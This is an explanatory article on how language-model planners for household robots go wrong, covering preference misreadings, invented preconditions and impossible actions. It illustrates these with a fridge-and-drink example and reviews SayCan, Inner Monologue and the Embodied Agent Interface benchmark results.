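# How language-model planners misread requests to robots: preference errors, invented conditions and impossible actions

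## From a spoken request to robot steps, and three ways the plan goes wrong

A robot that works in a home or an office has to turn requests such as "clear the table" into movements. Since about 2022, many research groups have given part of that job to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage. The model, called a planner in this role, reads the request and writes an ordered list of steps. Separate control software then drives the wheels and the arm. Some planners are vision-language models, which take in camera images as well as words.

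Earlier planning software needed an expert to describe the robot's world in a formal language before it could plan. A language model accepts ordinary speech, and its training text covers kitchens and offices in great detail. But people wrote that text mostly for other people, who have two hands and can see whether a door is open. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review by Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of physical grounding among the main difficulties with such models. Grounding means linking the words of a request to particular objects and states in the robot's surroundings.

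### One request, from words to movement

For example, a person on a sofa tells a wheeled robot with one arm and one gripper, "Bring me something cold to drink, I'd rather not have cola." The kitchen fridge is closed. It holds one bottle each of cola, juice and water, and the robot has a correct list of what is inside.

The planner has to interpret the goal, which is that the person ends up with a cold drink, preferably not the cola. It has to ground the request: "something cold" could be any of the three bottles, "me" is the person on the sofa, and the fridge door is shut. Then it chooses skills. A skill is an action that engineers have programmed or trained the robot to perform, such as "pick up the bottle". Every skill has preconditions, facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the changes it makes in the world when it succeeds. A correct plan looks like this,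 if the robot starts with an empty gripper:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Go to the fridge | The way is clear | The robot is at the fridge |
| 2. Open the fridge | Robot at the fridge; door shut; gripper empty | The door is open |
| 3. Take out the juice | Robot at the fridge; juice inside; door open; gripper empty | The gripper holds the juice; the juice is no longer in the fridge |
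| 4. Put the juice on the counter | Gripper holds the juice; free space within reach | The juice is on the counter; the gripper is empty |
| 5. Close the fridge | Robot at the fridge; door open; gripper empty | The door is shut |
| 6. Pick up the juice | Juice within reach; gripper empty | The gripper holds the juice |
| 7. Go to the sofa | The way is clear | The robot is at the sofa |
| 8. Hand over the juice | Robot at the sofa; gripper holds the juice; person ready to take it | The person has the juice; the gripper is empty |

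Steps 4 and 6 are necessary because the robot has a single gripper, which must be empty to close the door. A person would hold the bottle in one hand and shut the door with the other, and written instructions for fetching a drink would not mention the counter. Water would do as well as juice, since the request leaves that choice open.

Planning researchers often write such definitions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation from 1998 that lists each action's preconditions and effects. Step 3 could read:

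```
(:action take-out
  :parameters (?item ?container)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?container)
                     (inside ?item ?container)
                     (open ?container)
                     (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?item)
               (not (inside ?item ?container))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks, filled here by the juice and the fridge. A program can check a plan against these definitions. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. For each step, it checks that every precondition is in the list, then adds or deletes facts according to the effects ("not" marks a fact to delete). At the start, the list contains (inside juice fridge) and (gripper-empty) but not (open fridge), so "take-out" is illegal. Step 2 adds (open fridge), and the robot may then take out the juice.

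Systems differ in where this check happens. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a set of cooking tasks for testing planners, runs the finished plan through a program that tracks the state of a simulated kitchen step by step. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tracking to the language model and puts the check inside the skill. Its "Grab" skill reports a failure if the object does not exist or is out of reach, or if the robot already holds something, so the system detects a bad step only when the robot tries it.

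### The cola plan

If the planner writes the same eight steps with "cola" in place of "juice", every precondition still holds and every step runs. The person gets a cold drink, but it is the one they asked to avoid. This is a preference misreading, in which the plan pursues something other than what the user wanted because the planner misinterpreted the wording or the user's habits.

In the cola case, the planner had information about the person's preference and wrote a plan that went against it. Other requests leave the preference out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) give the example "Hand me my favorite drink", said to a robot that sees several drinks and has no information about the person's taste. Because the robot can't tell which drink is meant, they would have it abstain, which means withholding the plan, for instance by asking a question.

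"I'd rather not" is also weaker than "no cola". Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, define a soft constraint as a condition that the user would like to see met but accepts may go unmet, because meeting it costs too much or conflicts with something else. A strong constraint must hold in every valid plan. In their extension of PDDL, a ban on cola would be an ordinary part of the goal:

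```
(not (user-has cola))
```

The wish goes inside a wrapper, which gives it a name and makes it optional:

```
(preference no-cola (not (user-has cola)))
```

Suppose the cola is the only drink in the house. Under the ban, no valid plan exists, and the robot should come back and explain. Under the wish, bringing the cola is valid though not ideal, and asking first would be polite. A planner can therefore misread a mild wish as a prohibition and leave someone without a drink, or trade away a rule that the person meant strictly. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example in which a guest's gluten sensitivity is a strict rule, while the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is a preference.

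It is harder to specify when a wish should give way. Gerevini and Long attach a numerical penalty to each broken preference and let the planning software minimise the total. Suppose each step adds 1 to the total and bringing cola adds an extra 5. If the kitchen has only cola, bringing it takes eight steps, and fetching juice from the garage takes six more, then the cola plan totals 8 + 5 = 13 and the juice plan totals 14, so the robot brings cola. With a penalty of 7, the cola plan totals 15 and the robot fetches the juice instead. The person's "rather not" doesn't specify which penalty to use. If juice and water are next to the cola, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because avoiding the cola takes no extra steps and bringing it is wrong whether the request expresses a wish or a ban.

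### The open-fridge plan

Another planner produces this plan: "The fridge is open. Go to the fridge, take out the juice, go to the sofa, hand over the juice." Nothing in the scene shows that the fridge is open. An invented condition is an object, state or requirement that the plan relies on but that neither the scene nor the action's definition supports. Many papers call it a hallucinated precondition. Here the planner invented a state. It could also have invented an object, by sending the robot for iced tea that isn't in the scene, or a requirement, by requiring the robot to unlock a fridge that has no lock.

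A missed precondition is the opposite fault, in which the plan fails to meet a real precondition. *Prime the search* (2025), a paper on combining language models with motion planning, uses a related term and describes a plan that places a plate behind a closed door without opening it. The two faults are easy to confuse because one often causes the other. In the open-fridge plan, the step "open the fridge" is missing because of the invented state.

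A planner can also miss a precondition without inventing a condition, or invent a condition without missing a precondition. It may correctly describe the fridge as shut and still go straight to "take out the juice", without first opening the door. Or it may include every step the task needs but also try to unlock a fridge that has no lock, so the plan fails at that step. The list of steps alone does not always show which error occurred. "Go to the fridge, take out the juice" could result from wrongly treating the door as open or from failing to apply the rule that it must be open. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs the planner's own description of the scene, or needs to ask it separately whether the fridge is open and whether taking something out requires an open door.

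Sometimes the user supplies the false condition. Yeke and colleagues give the example of "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off. A planner that goes along with such a request did not invent the error, but its plan still relies on it. The better response is to point out the mistake.

### The two-hand plan

The last faulty plan gets the drink right and opens the fridge, but after step 6 it adds: "Hold the bottle in one hand and unscrew the cap with the other." The robot has only one hand. This is a capability error, a step that needs a limb, sensor, reach or strength that the robot lacks. Yeke and colleagues give a sensory example, in which a robot with a camera and a gripper but no sense of smell is asked, "Does the orange smell bad?" During trials for *Butter-Bench* (2025), which put language models in charge of a real robot, a model steered its robot down stairs before the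 testers had told it that it had wheels. Telling it about the wheels was simple, but the testers point out that listing every such limit of a complicated machine in advance is not practical. This makes capability errors hard to rule out by instruction alone.

Impossible actions can be hard to tell from missed preconditions. If the robot tries to close the fridge while it holds the juice, the trouble also comes from having one gripper. Lu and colleagues accordingly class a grab with full hands as a fault of embodiment, a failure to respect the agent's body. Yet the robot can repair the plan by putting the juice down first. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise describes grasping as *temporarily* unavailable to an agent with both hands full. A useful test is whether any step the robot can perform would make the failing step possible.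 Putting the juice down frees the gripper, so that plan has missed a precondition. Unscrewing the bottle needs a second hand, which none of the robot's skills can provide. The sensible repair is to drop the unscrewing, which nobody asked for, and hand over a closed bottle.

### Three meanings of "affordance error"

Much of the literature calls some of these mistakes "affordance errors", which is a misleading term. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word affordance for what an environment makes possible for an agent. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, 2021) describes affordances as an agent's possibilities for performing actions with an object. An affordance in this sense depends on both the agent and the object, and a robot usually has to estimate whether it exists. Something can go wrong with the agent, the object or the estimate.

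Some steps are impossible for any robot because the object does not allow the action. The clearest name for this is "object affordance error". Lu and colleagues list pouring a solid and chopping a liquid. In the kitchen example, "open the juice-shaped fridge magnet" would qualify.

Other researchers use "affordance" to mean what the robot's body can do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a system that divides chores between a person and a robot, and their "affordance model" measures the robot's capabilities. In this usage the two-hand plan contains an affordance error, even though anyone with two hands could unscrew the bottle's cap. The term "capability error" avoids this ambiguity.

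The remaining meaning comes from SayCan, a system that picks steps by usefulness and feasibility. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues use "affordance function" for the estimated probability that a skill will succeed from the current state. An affordance error in this sense is a wrong estimate, such as a high one for "take out the juice" while the door is still shut, or a low one when the door is open and the bottle is in plain view. Older design theory has terms for both cases. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020), a survey, recounts William Gaver's distinction between a false affordance, such as a placebo button that does nothing when pressed, and a hidden one, which exists but is not evident. Feasibility also changes from moment to moment. In an example from *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), picking up a block is an affordance when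 the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room.

These differences get lost when papers are grouped together. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines affordance errors as incorrect reasoning about possible object actions. Under that heading it cites both the SayCan paper, where the term concerns an estimate of success, and work that applies the term to objects. Counts of "affordance errors" from the two would not be comparable, because one would count miscalibrated estimates and the other would count misunderstandings of objects.

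### Why the success rate hides the cause

The success rate is the share of tasks in which the plan reaches the goal. Execution success is a looser measure and counts only whether every step could run. If the robot stops at the first step that fails, the four plans score as follows:

| Plan | Every step runs | Person has a cold drink | Person has a cold drink other than cola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
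| Correct plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cola plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-fridge plan | No | No | No |
| Two-hand plan | No | No | No |

The open-fridge plan and the two-hand plan have identical rows. The cola plan passes or fails depending on whether whoever wrote the test included the user's preference in the goal. Two planners could each succeed on 70 of 100 requests, with one failing the remaining 30 because it ignores preferences and the other because of closed doors. Better camera images might help the second planner but would not help the first, which needs to interpret the request correctly.

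A flawed plan can also succeed by accident. If somebody happens to have left the fridge open, the open-fridge plan works and the score doesn't show that the planner invented the condition. Supporting software may also correct the planner's mistake. *LookPlanGraph* (2025), for example, describes a rule that adds the missing "open" step when a plan includes picking up something inside a closed container. And if the robot skips impossible steps instead of stopping, the two-hand plan delivers a sealed bottle of juice and counts as a success.

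A failed plan can contain more than one error. A planner could wrongly choose the cola and also treat the fridge as open. The robot would stop at the door, and the log would show only a blocked step. Once an engineer fixed the door problem, the execution score would rise, but the robot would still bring the person on the sofa a cola. To find the second error beforehand, someone has to check the whole plan against the request, the scene and the robot's body. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes automatic error sorting in place of a single final score for this reason.

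## SayCan: choosing steps by usefulness and feasibility

Early language-model planners often wrote sensible plans that could not be carried out. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, published in January 2022, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether a language model could break household tasks into steps without further training. They tried the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home that accepts only a fixed set of actions, and the steps often matched none of them. To address this, they gave the planner existing plans as examples and replaced each step it wrote with the permitted action closest in meaning.

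They scored plans on executability (whether the simulator can run the plan) and correctness (whether people judge that it would accomplish the task). Replacing steps with the closest permitted actions made plans much more executable, but the human judgements showed a trade-off with correctness. For example, the planner might write "pour the juice into a glass" when the closest permitted action is "put the juice on the counter". The simulator can run the new step, but the juice is never poured. Matching steps to a list also ignores the current state of the room, so "take out the juice" may be permitted while the fridge door is shut.

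### The rule

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google and the robot company Everyday Robots released in April 2022, added a check on the current state. Before every step, it gave each skill on a fixed list two scores and multiplied them:

score = (chance that the skill is the right next step) × (chance that the skill succeeds now)

The usefulness score came from the language model. SayCan gave the model the request, the steps so far and 17 worked examples, then computed the probability the model assigned to each skill's name as the next line. Because the model only scored the listed skills instead of writing freely, it could not choose a step outside the list.

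In principle, the feasibility score came from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Ahn and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which improves a program through trial and error. The reward was 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward was roughly the chance of success. The function's inputs were the camera image and the name of the skill.

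Multiplying the usefulness and feasibility scores assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress on the request, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product. SayCan then added that skill to the list of past steps and scored the skills again, repeating this until "done" had the highest score.

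Suppose the robot from the drinks example has reached the fridge and the door is still shut. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take out the juice | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Open the fridge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Take out the cola | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

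Taking out the juice has the highest usefulness, so a robot guided by the language model alone would drive its gripper into the closed fridge door. SayCan multiplies usefulness by feasibility, so it chooses "open the fridge" first. Once the door is open, the feasibility of taking out the juice might rise to 0.85, and SayCan can choose that skill next.

### Where the feasibility scores came from

In the kitchen trials, only the "pick up" skills used a learned value function. Its raw output needed adjusting before it could serve as a probability, so Ahn and colleagues mapped values of 0.2 or less to 0 and values of 0.5 or more to 1, and scaled the values in between linearly. A raw value of 0.35, for example, became 0.5.

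Simple rules set the scores for the other skills. The score for "go to" fell with distance, from 1 at the destination to 0 at 100 metres, so every place within ten metres scored at least 0.9. "Put down" always scored 1, even with an empty gripper, because the team found that the language model already ordered placing after picking up. "Done" always scored 0.1.

A later test with drawers treated every drawer skill as feasible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. "Take the object out of the drawer" therefore scored as feasible even when the drawer was shut, the same mistake as in the open-fridge plan. The planner still got the order right in all 21 drawer requests because of the language model and the examples in its prompt where the drawer is opened first. The robot completed only 33% of the requests, mostly because it did not open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

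### The kitchen trials

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions from seven families, with 15 objects and five locations. The robot had one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Three people judged whether each plan could achieve the request, even if the robot failed to carry it out. Three people watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. In each case, two of the three had to agree.

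These are the results from August 2022, with Google's PaLM as the language model, in a mock kitchen where the robot had also learned its skills. The last column shows what happened when the team removed the feasibility score:

| Family | Instructions | Example | Correct plan | Task done | Correct plan without feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single skill | 15 | "Let go of the coke can" | 100% | 100% | 73% |
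| Abstract nouns | 15 | "Bring me a fruit" | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs | 15 | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Structured language | 15 | "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Embodiment | 11 | "Put the coke on the counter", from various starting points | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87% | 87% | 67% |
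| Long tasks | 15 | Throw away a spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | | 84% | 74% | 67% |

Feasibility scoring helped most in the embodiment family, where the right step depends on where the robot is and what it is holding. It raised the number of correct plans from two to seven out of 11. Ahn and colleagues also tried a method close to that of *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, in which the model writes freely and software replaces each step with the most similar skill. This method produced correct plans for 74% of the instructions, compared with 84% for SayCan.

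In a real office kitchen, the planner chose the right steps for 81% of requests, almost as many as in the mock kitchen, but the robot completed 60%. The gap between planning and execution success grew from 10 percentage points in the mock kitchen to 21 in the real one.

The team attributed 65% of planning errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility estimates. Since 84% of the 101 plans were correct, these shares represent only about ten and six failures, and a few different outcomes would have changed them noticeably. The breakdown also groups errors by the component responsible, so a misread preference and a forgotten second item both count as language-model errors, although they need different repairs.

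In most failures on long tasks, the language model ended the plan early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. The low fixed feasibility score for "done" only partly prevented this. Suppose the robot has delivered a drink but not the apple the person also asked for, and the model gives "done" a usefulness score of 0.92 and "find an apple" a score of 0.08 (both invented for this example). If the apple is three metres away, multiplying usefulness by feasibility gives 0.092 for "done" and about 0.078 for "find an apple", so the robot stops. The feasibility score for "done" was the same whether or not the task was complete, so it could not correct the mistake.

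### When the feasibility estimate is wrong

In two of the failures that Ahn and colleagues illustrate, the value function underestimated the robot's ability to pick up an object. The objects were two bags of chips in one case, where the robot approached the counter twice, and a sponge in the other. The robot had a skill for picking up both kinds of object, and a language model alone might have selected that step.

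Low feasibility estimates can sharply reduce a planner's success rate, as happened with a later system that built on SayCan's scoring. In *SayCanPay*, Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023) trained a separate feasibility model on plans from an expert program. In one simulated task, a planner had to put coloured blocks into bowls. On familiar scenes, the language model Flan-T5 succeeded in 96 of 100 cases with or without the feasibility score. On unfamiliar scenes, such as those with new colours, it succeeded in 94 cases without the score and only 26 with it. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the feasibility model had not learned to handle unfamiliar scenes. If so, it was rejecting steps that the language model had got right.

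Feasibility estimates that were too high caused a different problem, because SayCan added each chosen skill to the list of completed steps without checking that it had worked. If the robot dropped the bottle, the list given to the language model still included picking it up. The next feasibility scores might reflect the failure, but the planner received no report of it.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested this weakness in SayCan's kitchen setting. They ran 120 trials and deliberately made skills fail in some of them. In those trials, SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and none of the drawer tasks or the longer tasks that involved moving around. Their own system kept SayCan's value functions but also gave the language model text feedback on whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were present. Under the same disturbances, it completed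 33.3% of the simple manipulation tasks, 44.4% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the longer tasks. Over all the trials, disturbed or not, SayCan succeeded in 30.8% and the new system in 60.4%.

People supplied the object reports in these trials, so the gain shows the benefit of accurate feedback, not how well a camera system would have done. Huang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes ignored even accurate feedback and proposed steps with objects that were not there. Repair also depends on correctly judging whether a precondition holds, an ability that the later benchmark ViPlan tests in vision-language models.

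### What the product cannot repair

The feasibility score does not measure what the person wants. Suppose the fridge is open and the language model misreads the request, scoring the cola 0.50 and the juice 0.30. If both bottles have a feasibility score of 0.85, the products are 0.425 and 0.255, and the robot brings the cola. When two skills are equally feasible, multiplying by feasibility does not change how the language model ranked them.

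The product can even introduce a preference error. Suppose the model prefers the juice, at 0.55 against 0.35, but the juice is at the back of the shelf and the robot has only a 0.50 chance of grasping it. The products are now 0.275 for the juice and 0.298 for the cola. The robot brings the drink the person wanted to avoid because it is easier to pick up. That might be acceptable for a mild wish, but the same sum would override a strict ban. (These numbers are invented too.)

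Requests like the one about cola were a known weakness of SayCan. Ahn and colleagues report that it struggled with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple, and with what they call ambiguous references, such as a request for a drink with caffeine. The caffeine request is more indirect than ambiguous, because the planner has to know which drinks contain caffeine. Ahn and colleagues give no failure rate for either problem, and only one of the 101 instructions they list, a request for something that is not a fruit, contains an explicit negation.

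Their remedy was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model first wrote a short explanation of the request and SayCan then took that explanation into account when scoring the skills. In one example from Google Research's online demonstration, *PaLM-SayCan*, a person dislikes caffeinated soda and wants something else to drink. The model explains that the person wants a drink "that isn't caffeinated", and the robot brings water. Water suits the request, but the explanation would also have ruled out tea, although the person objected only to caffeinated soda. The evidence for the remedy is a few successful examples, and the prompt used for the published ones already contained a solved request for "something that isn't a fruit".

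SayCan could select steps only from a fixed list of skills. This prevented a one-armed robot with no "unscrew the cap" skill from attempting the two-hand plan, but it also prevented the robot from doing anything its engineers had not prepared. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, still describes tasks that need a skill missing from the library as unsupported. SayCan's list also had no skill for asking the person what they meant. A later system, CATWAY, chooses between asking, acting and refusing.

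### What later planners kept

Several later planners still multiplied scores to choose a step, as SayCan did, but changed the scores. SayCan considered only the next step, so it could choose one that was feasible but did not help reach the goal. Hazra and colleagues added a third factor, an estimate of how much a step helps reach the goal, and searched over several possible plans at once. In a simulated task of fetching objects from locked rooms, the language model Vicuna succeeded in 62 of 100 cases on its own, in 81 with feasibility added and in 88 with all three factors, even without the wider search.

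According to the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Text2Motion, another successor, still multiplied usefulness by feasibility but looked ahead by calculating both over the states that its planned movements would produce. This matters when an easy step interferes with a later one, as when a one-armed robot picks up a bottle just before it has to close a door.

*Grounded Decoding* (2023) let the planner compose new instructions instead of choosing from the fixed list. It combined the language model's probabilities with those of feasibility models at each word or word fragment.

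A result labelled "SayCan" in a later paper may not describe the 2022 system. The version that Hazra and colleagues tested wrote the whole plan before acting and used their own feasibility model. *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments* (2024) used SayCan as a baseline but replaced its learned value function with perfect information about the visible objects. This change removes the estimation errors that accounted for about a third of the planning failures in the original trials.

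Google's newer robot planners still use one model to plan and another to move the robot, but the planner now sends its instructions in ordinary language. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the planner sends instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" to an action model and estimates how far the task has progressed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, can send its steps to any such action model. Open-ended instructions free the planner from a fixed list of skills, but they don't guarantee that the robot has the skill for every step.

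Checking the result after each step can make up for some of that. The planner in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) commands existing skills, uses the robot's observations to verify the outcome, and tries to recover from failures. This check can show that the fridge is still shut, but it can catch the wrong drink only if the planner interpreted the person's preference correctly when it set the goal.

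## The Embodied Agent Interface: sorting planning errors by type

The Embodied Agent Interface is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, that Li and colleagues released in October 2024 and used to test 18 language models. It sorts planning errors by what is wrong with the plan, such as a skipped step, an object that isn't there or a mistaken goal, whereas the SayCan team sorted them by the component responsible.

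The whole test takes place in text. The planner reads a correct description of the relevant objects in a simulated home, so its mistakes come from how it interprets the request or reasons about the steps, rather than from a problem like a blurred camera image.

### Four modules, tested one at a time

Li and colleagues split planning into four jobs, which they call modules:

| Module | The model receives | The model writes |
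| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal interpretation | The request and the starting scene | The conditions that count as success |
| Subgoal decomposition | The scene and the correct goal | A series of intermediate states |
| Action sequencing | The scene and the correct goal | A list of steps |
| Transition modelling | The names of the actions, with the scene and goal | Each action's preconditions and effects |

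For a request to clean the fridge, the subgoals might be, in order, that the cloth is soaked, the robot is holding it, the robot is next to the fridge, and the fridge is clean. An action sequence for the same job lists commands, such as "grasp the cloth" and "turn on the tap". Since a simulator can't run a list of states, a search program first finds actions that lead from each subgoal to the next.

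The Embodied Agent Interface tests a model on one job at a time and supplies correct answers for the others. A model that misreads requests can still score well on action sequencing because it is given the correct goal. This shows which job a model fails at, but it makes planners look better than they would be in use. When GPT-4o had to interpret the goal itself before breaking it into subgoals, its success rate in one of the simulators fell from 48% to 38%.

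### Goals that include an order

A goal often describes only how the room should look at the end, which is not enough for a request such as "Air the kitchen, then shut the window." If the window is shut at the start, a robot can satisfy such a goal by doing nothing.

The benchmark therefore writes goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The window request could become:

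```
open(window) then closed(window)
```

The formula "A then B" is true if the run can be split into two parts so that A happens in the first and B in the second, even if A does not stay true. Each goal the models write lists any required actions in order, followed by conditions on the final state joined by "and".

Li and colleagues use only part of the logic. Their version has "and", "or", "not" and "then", and it can refer to all objects of a kind or to an exact number of them. It leaves out "always" and "until", so it can't directly express a rule such as "keep the milk cold the whole time".

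They took the tasks from two existing simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR:

| | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 338 | 100 |
| Average steps in the reference plan | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| Goal conditions about one object's state | 340 | 153 |
| Goal conditions about a relation between objects | 299 | 520 |
| Goal conditions that require an action | 162 | None |
| Action definitions | 33 | 30 |

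Required actions cover requests that don't change any object in the room. The goal for "pet the cat", for example, has to include touching the cat.

BEHAVIOR goals often allow several outcomes. If each of two jars must hold one apple, either apple can go in either jar. More objects allow more combinations, and the average BEHAVIOR task has more than 4,000 acceptable versions of its goal.

### Scoring a goal by hand

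To score goal interpretation, the benchmark compares the model's conditions with a reference goal. A condition in both is a true positive (TP). One that only the model lists is a false positive (FP), and one that only the reference lists is a false negative (FN). Three scores follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's conditions that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference conditions that the model found
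- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines the two and is high only when both are high

Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, a study of goal interpretation on this benchmark, use the instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher" as an example. Its reference goal has five conditions. Suppose a model forgets the soap and adds that the dishwasher is open, which is necessary only during loading:

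| Condition | In the reference | In the prediction | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishwasher closed | Yes | Yes | TP |
| Dishwasher switched on | Yes | Yes | TP |
| Plate in the dishwasher | Yes | Yes | TP |
| Cup in the dishwasher | Yes | Yes | TP |
| Soap in the dishwasher | Yes | No | FN |
| Dishwasher open | No | Yes | FP |

Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/5, and F1 is 8/10, or 0.8. Without the extra condition, precision would be 1 and F1 would be 8/9, or 0.889, the figure Lei and Liang give for a goal that lacks only the soap. If the model reversed a relation and said the dishwasher was in the plate, that would count as both a false positive and a false negative.

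A goal can have a high F1 score even if no plan can achieve it, because F1 measures only how closely the goal resembles the reference. The goal in the table scores 0.8, although it requires the dishwasher to be open and closed at once.

### Open freezers and chicken on the table

These are the 2024 results for goal interpretation, in per cent:

| Model | VirtualHome precision | VirtualHome recall | VirtualHome F1 | BEHAVIOR precision | BEHAVIOR recall | BEHAVIOR F1 |
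| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.7 | 69.6 | 33.0 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| o1-preview | 31.8 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.6 | 39.3 | 36.2 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 59.1 | 36.5 | 76.5 | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 64.7 | 78.3 | 70.9 |

An appendix to the paper lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 in VirtualHome as 82.0%, but the main results list it as 36.2%, which is the value its precision and recall produce.

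In VirtualHome, the main problem was adding conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 70% of the reference conditions, but nearly four out of five conditions it listed were not in the reference. The gap was wider for required actions, with 98.8% recall and 14.0% precision.

Many of the extra conditions were intermediate states that the models wrongly included in the final goal. Given the task "Drink", GPT-4o listed an open freezer and water inside a glass as goals. A robot may have to open the freezer to get the water, but if the open door is a goal, it will leave the door open. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were reasoning step by step, as they often do when answering questions, and put those steps into the goal because the instructions left no other place for them.

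The other common fault was leaving out relations that people rarely mention. For the task "serving a meal", the chicken is on a plate and the plate is on the table in the reference, but all the models put the chicken directly on the table. People say "put the chicken on the table" and take the plate for granted, so plates appear less often in the text a model learns from than in real kitchens. This mismatch between what people write and what is usually true is called reporting bias.

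Some omissions are less clearly mistakes than the missing plate. In "cleaning sneakers", every model left out the condition that the shoes end up on the floor. Someone who asks for clean shoes might be happy to find them on a shelf, so the score here partly measures whether the model predicted what the task's writers had in mind.

A preference misreading like the cola plan would also fall under goal interpretation, but these tasks are unlikely to elicit one because their instructions tend to specify the result. For example, one instruction tells the robot what to clean with a rag and where to leave the rag afterwards.

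### How the simulator labels a failed step

For action sequencing, a program first checks the form of the plan and then runs it step by step. These are the seven labels it can assign, with examples from the fridge kitchen:

| Label | What the program finds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing error | The answer breaks the required format | The list stops in the middle of a step |
| Hallucination | The simulator has no such action or object | "Pick up the iced tea" when there is none |
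| Wrong argument count | The step names too many or too few objects | "Put the juice on", with no surface named |
| Object affordance error | The object doesn't allow the action | "Open the shelf" |
| Additional step | The intended effect is already true | "Open the fridge" when it is open |
| Missing step | A precondition is false and has never been true | "Take out the juice" when nobody has opened the fridge |
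| Wrong order | A precondition is false but was true earlier | Open the fridge, close it, then "take out the juice" |

The program applies the last four tests in the order shown. It checks whether the object allows the action, then whether the effect is already true, then whether the preconditions hold. If a precondition doesn't hold, the program checks the earlier states to choose between "missing step" and "wrong order".

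The "wrong order" label can be misleading about how to repair a plan. In one VirtualHome plan, the agent has to plug in a light while holding a novel in one hand and a pair of spectacles in the other. The error is labelled "wrong order" because the agent's hands were empty earlier, but the simplest repair is to add a step that puts something down. Missing steps and wrong order are both missed preconditions, so it makes sense to add them together when comparing omission with invention.

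The affordance label mostly covers errors about what an object allows, such as a plan to slice a carving knife. It also covers a plan to hold a fridge, which fails because the fridge is too big. Whether an object is too big to hold also depends on the agent's body, but the benchmark has no separate label for bodily limits. PAC Bench tests those limits directly.

### Omission and invention in the results

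BEHAVIOR has 100 instructions, so each figure in this table is both a percentage and a number of plans:

| Model | Goal reached | Every step ran | Missing step | Wrong order | Object affordance | Hallucination | Additional step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 81 | 91 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 69 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 53 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
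| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 54 | 39 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 42 | 38 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31 plans that failed to run. In 30 of them a precondition was unmet, and the other included an action that its object didn't support. The model never named an object or action that the simulator lacked. Omission was also far more common than hallucination for the other four models.

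Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have invented conditions and still scored zero for hallucination, because the label covers only names. The open-fridge plan, for example, would count as a missing step, as if the planner had forgotten to open the door. The prompt also listed the objects in the scene, which made the model less likely to invent one. HEAL, a later benchmark, modifies these tasks to test whether models invent objects.

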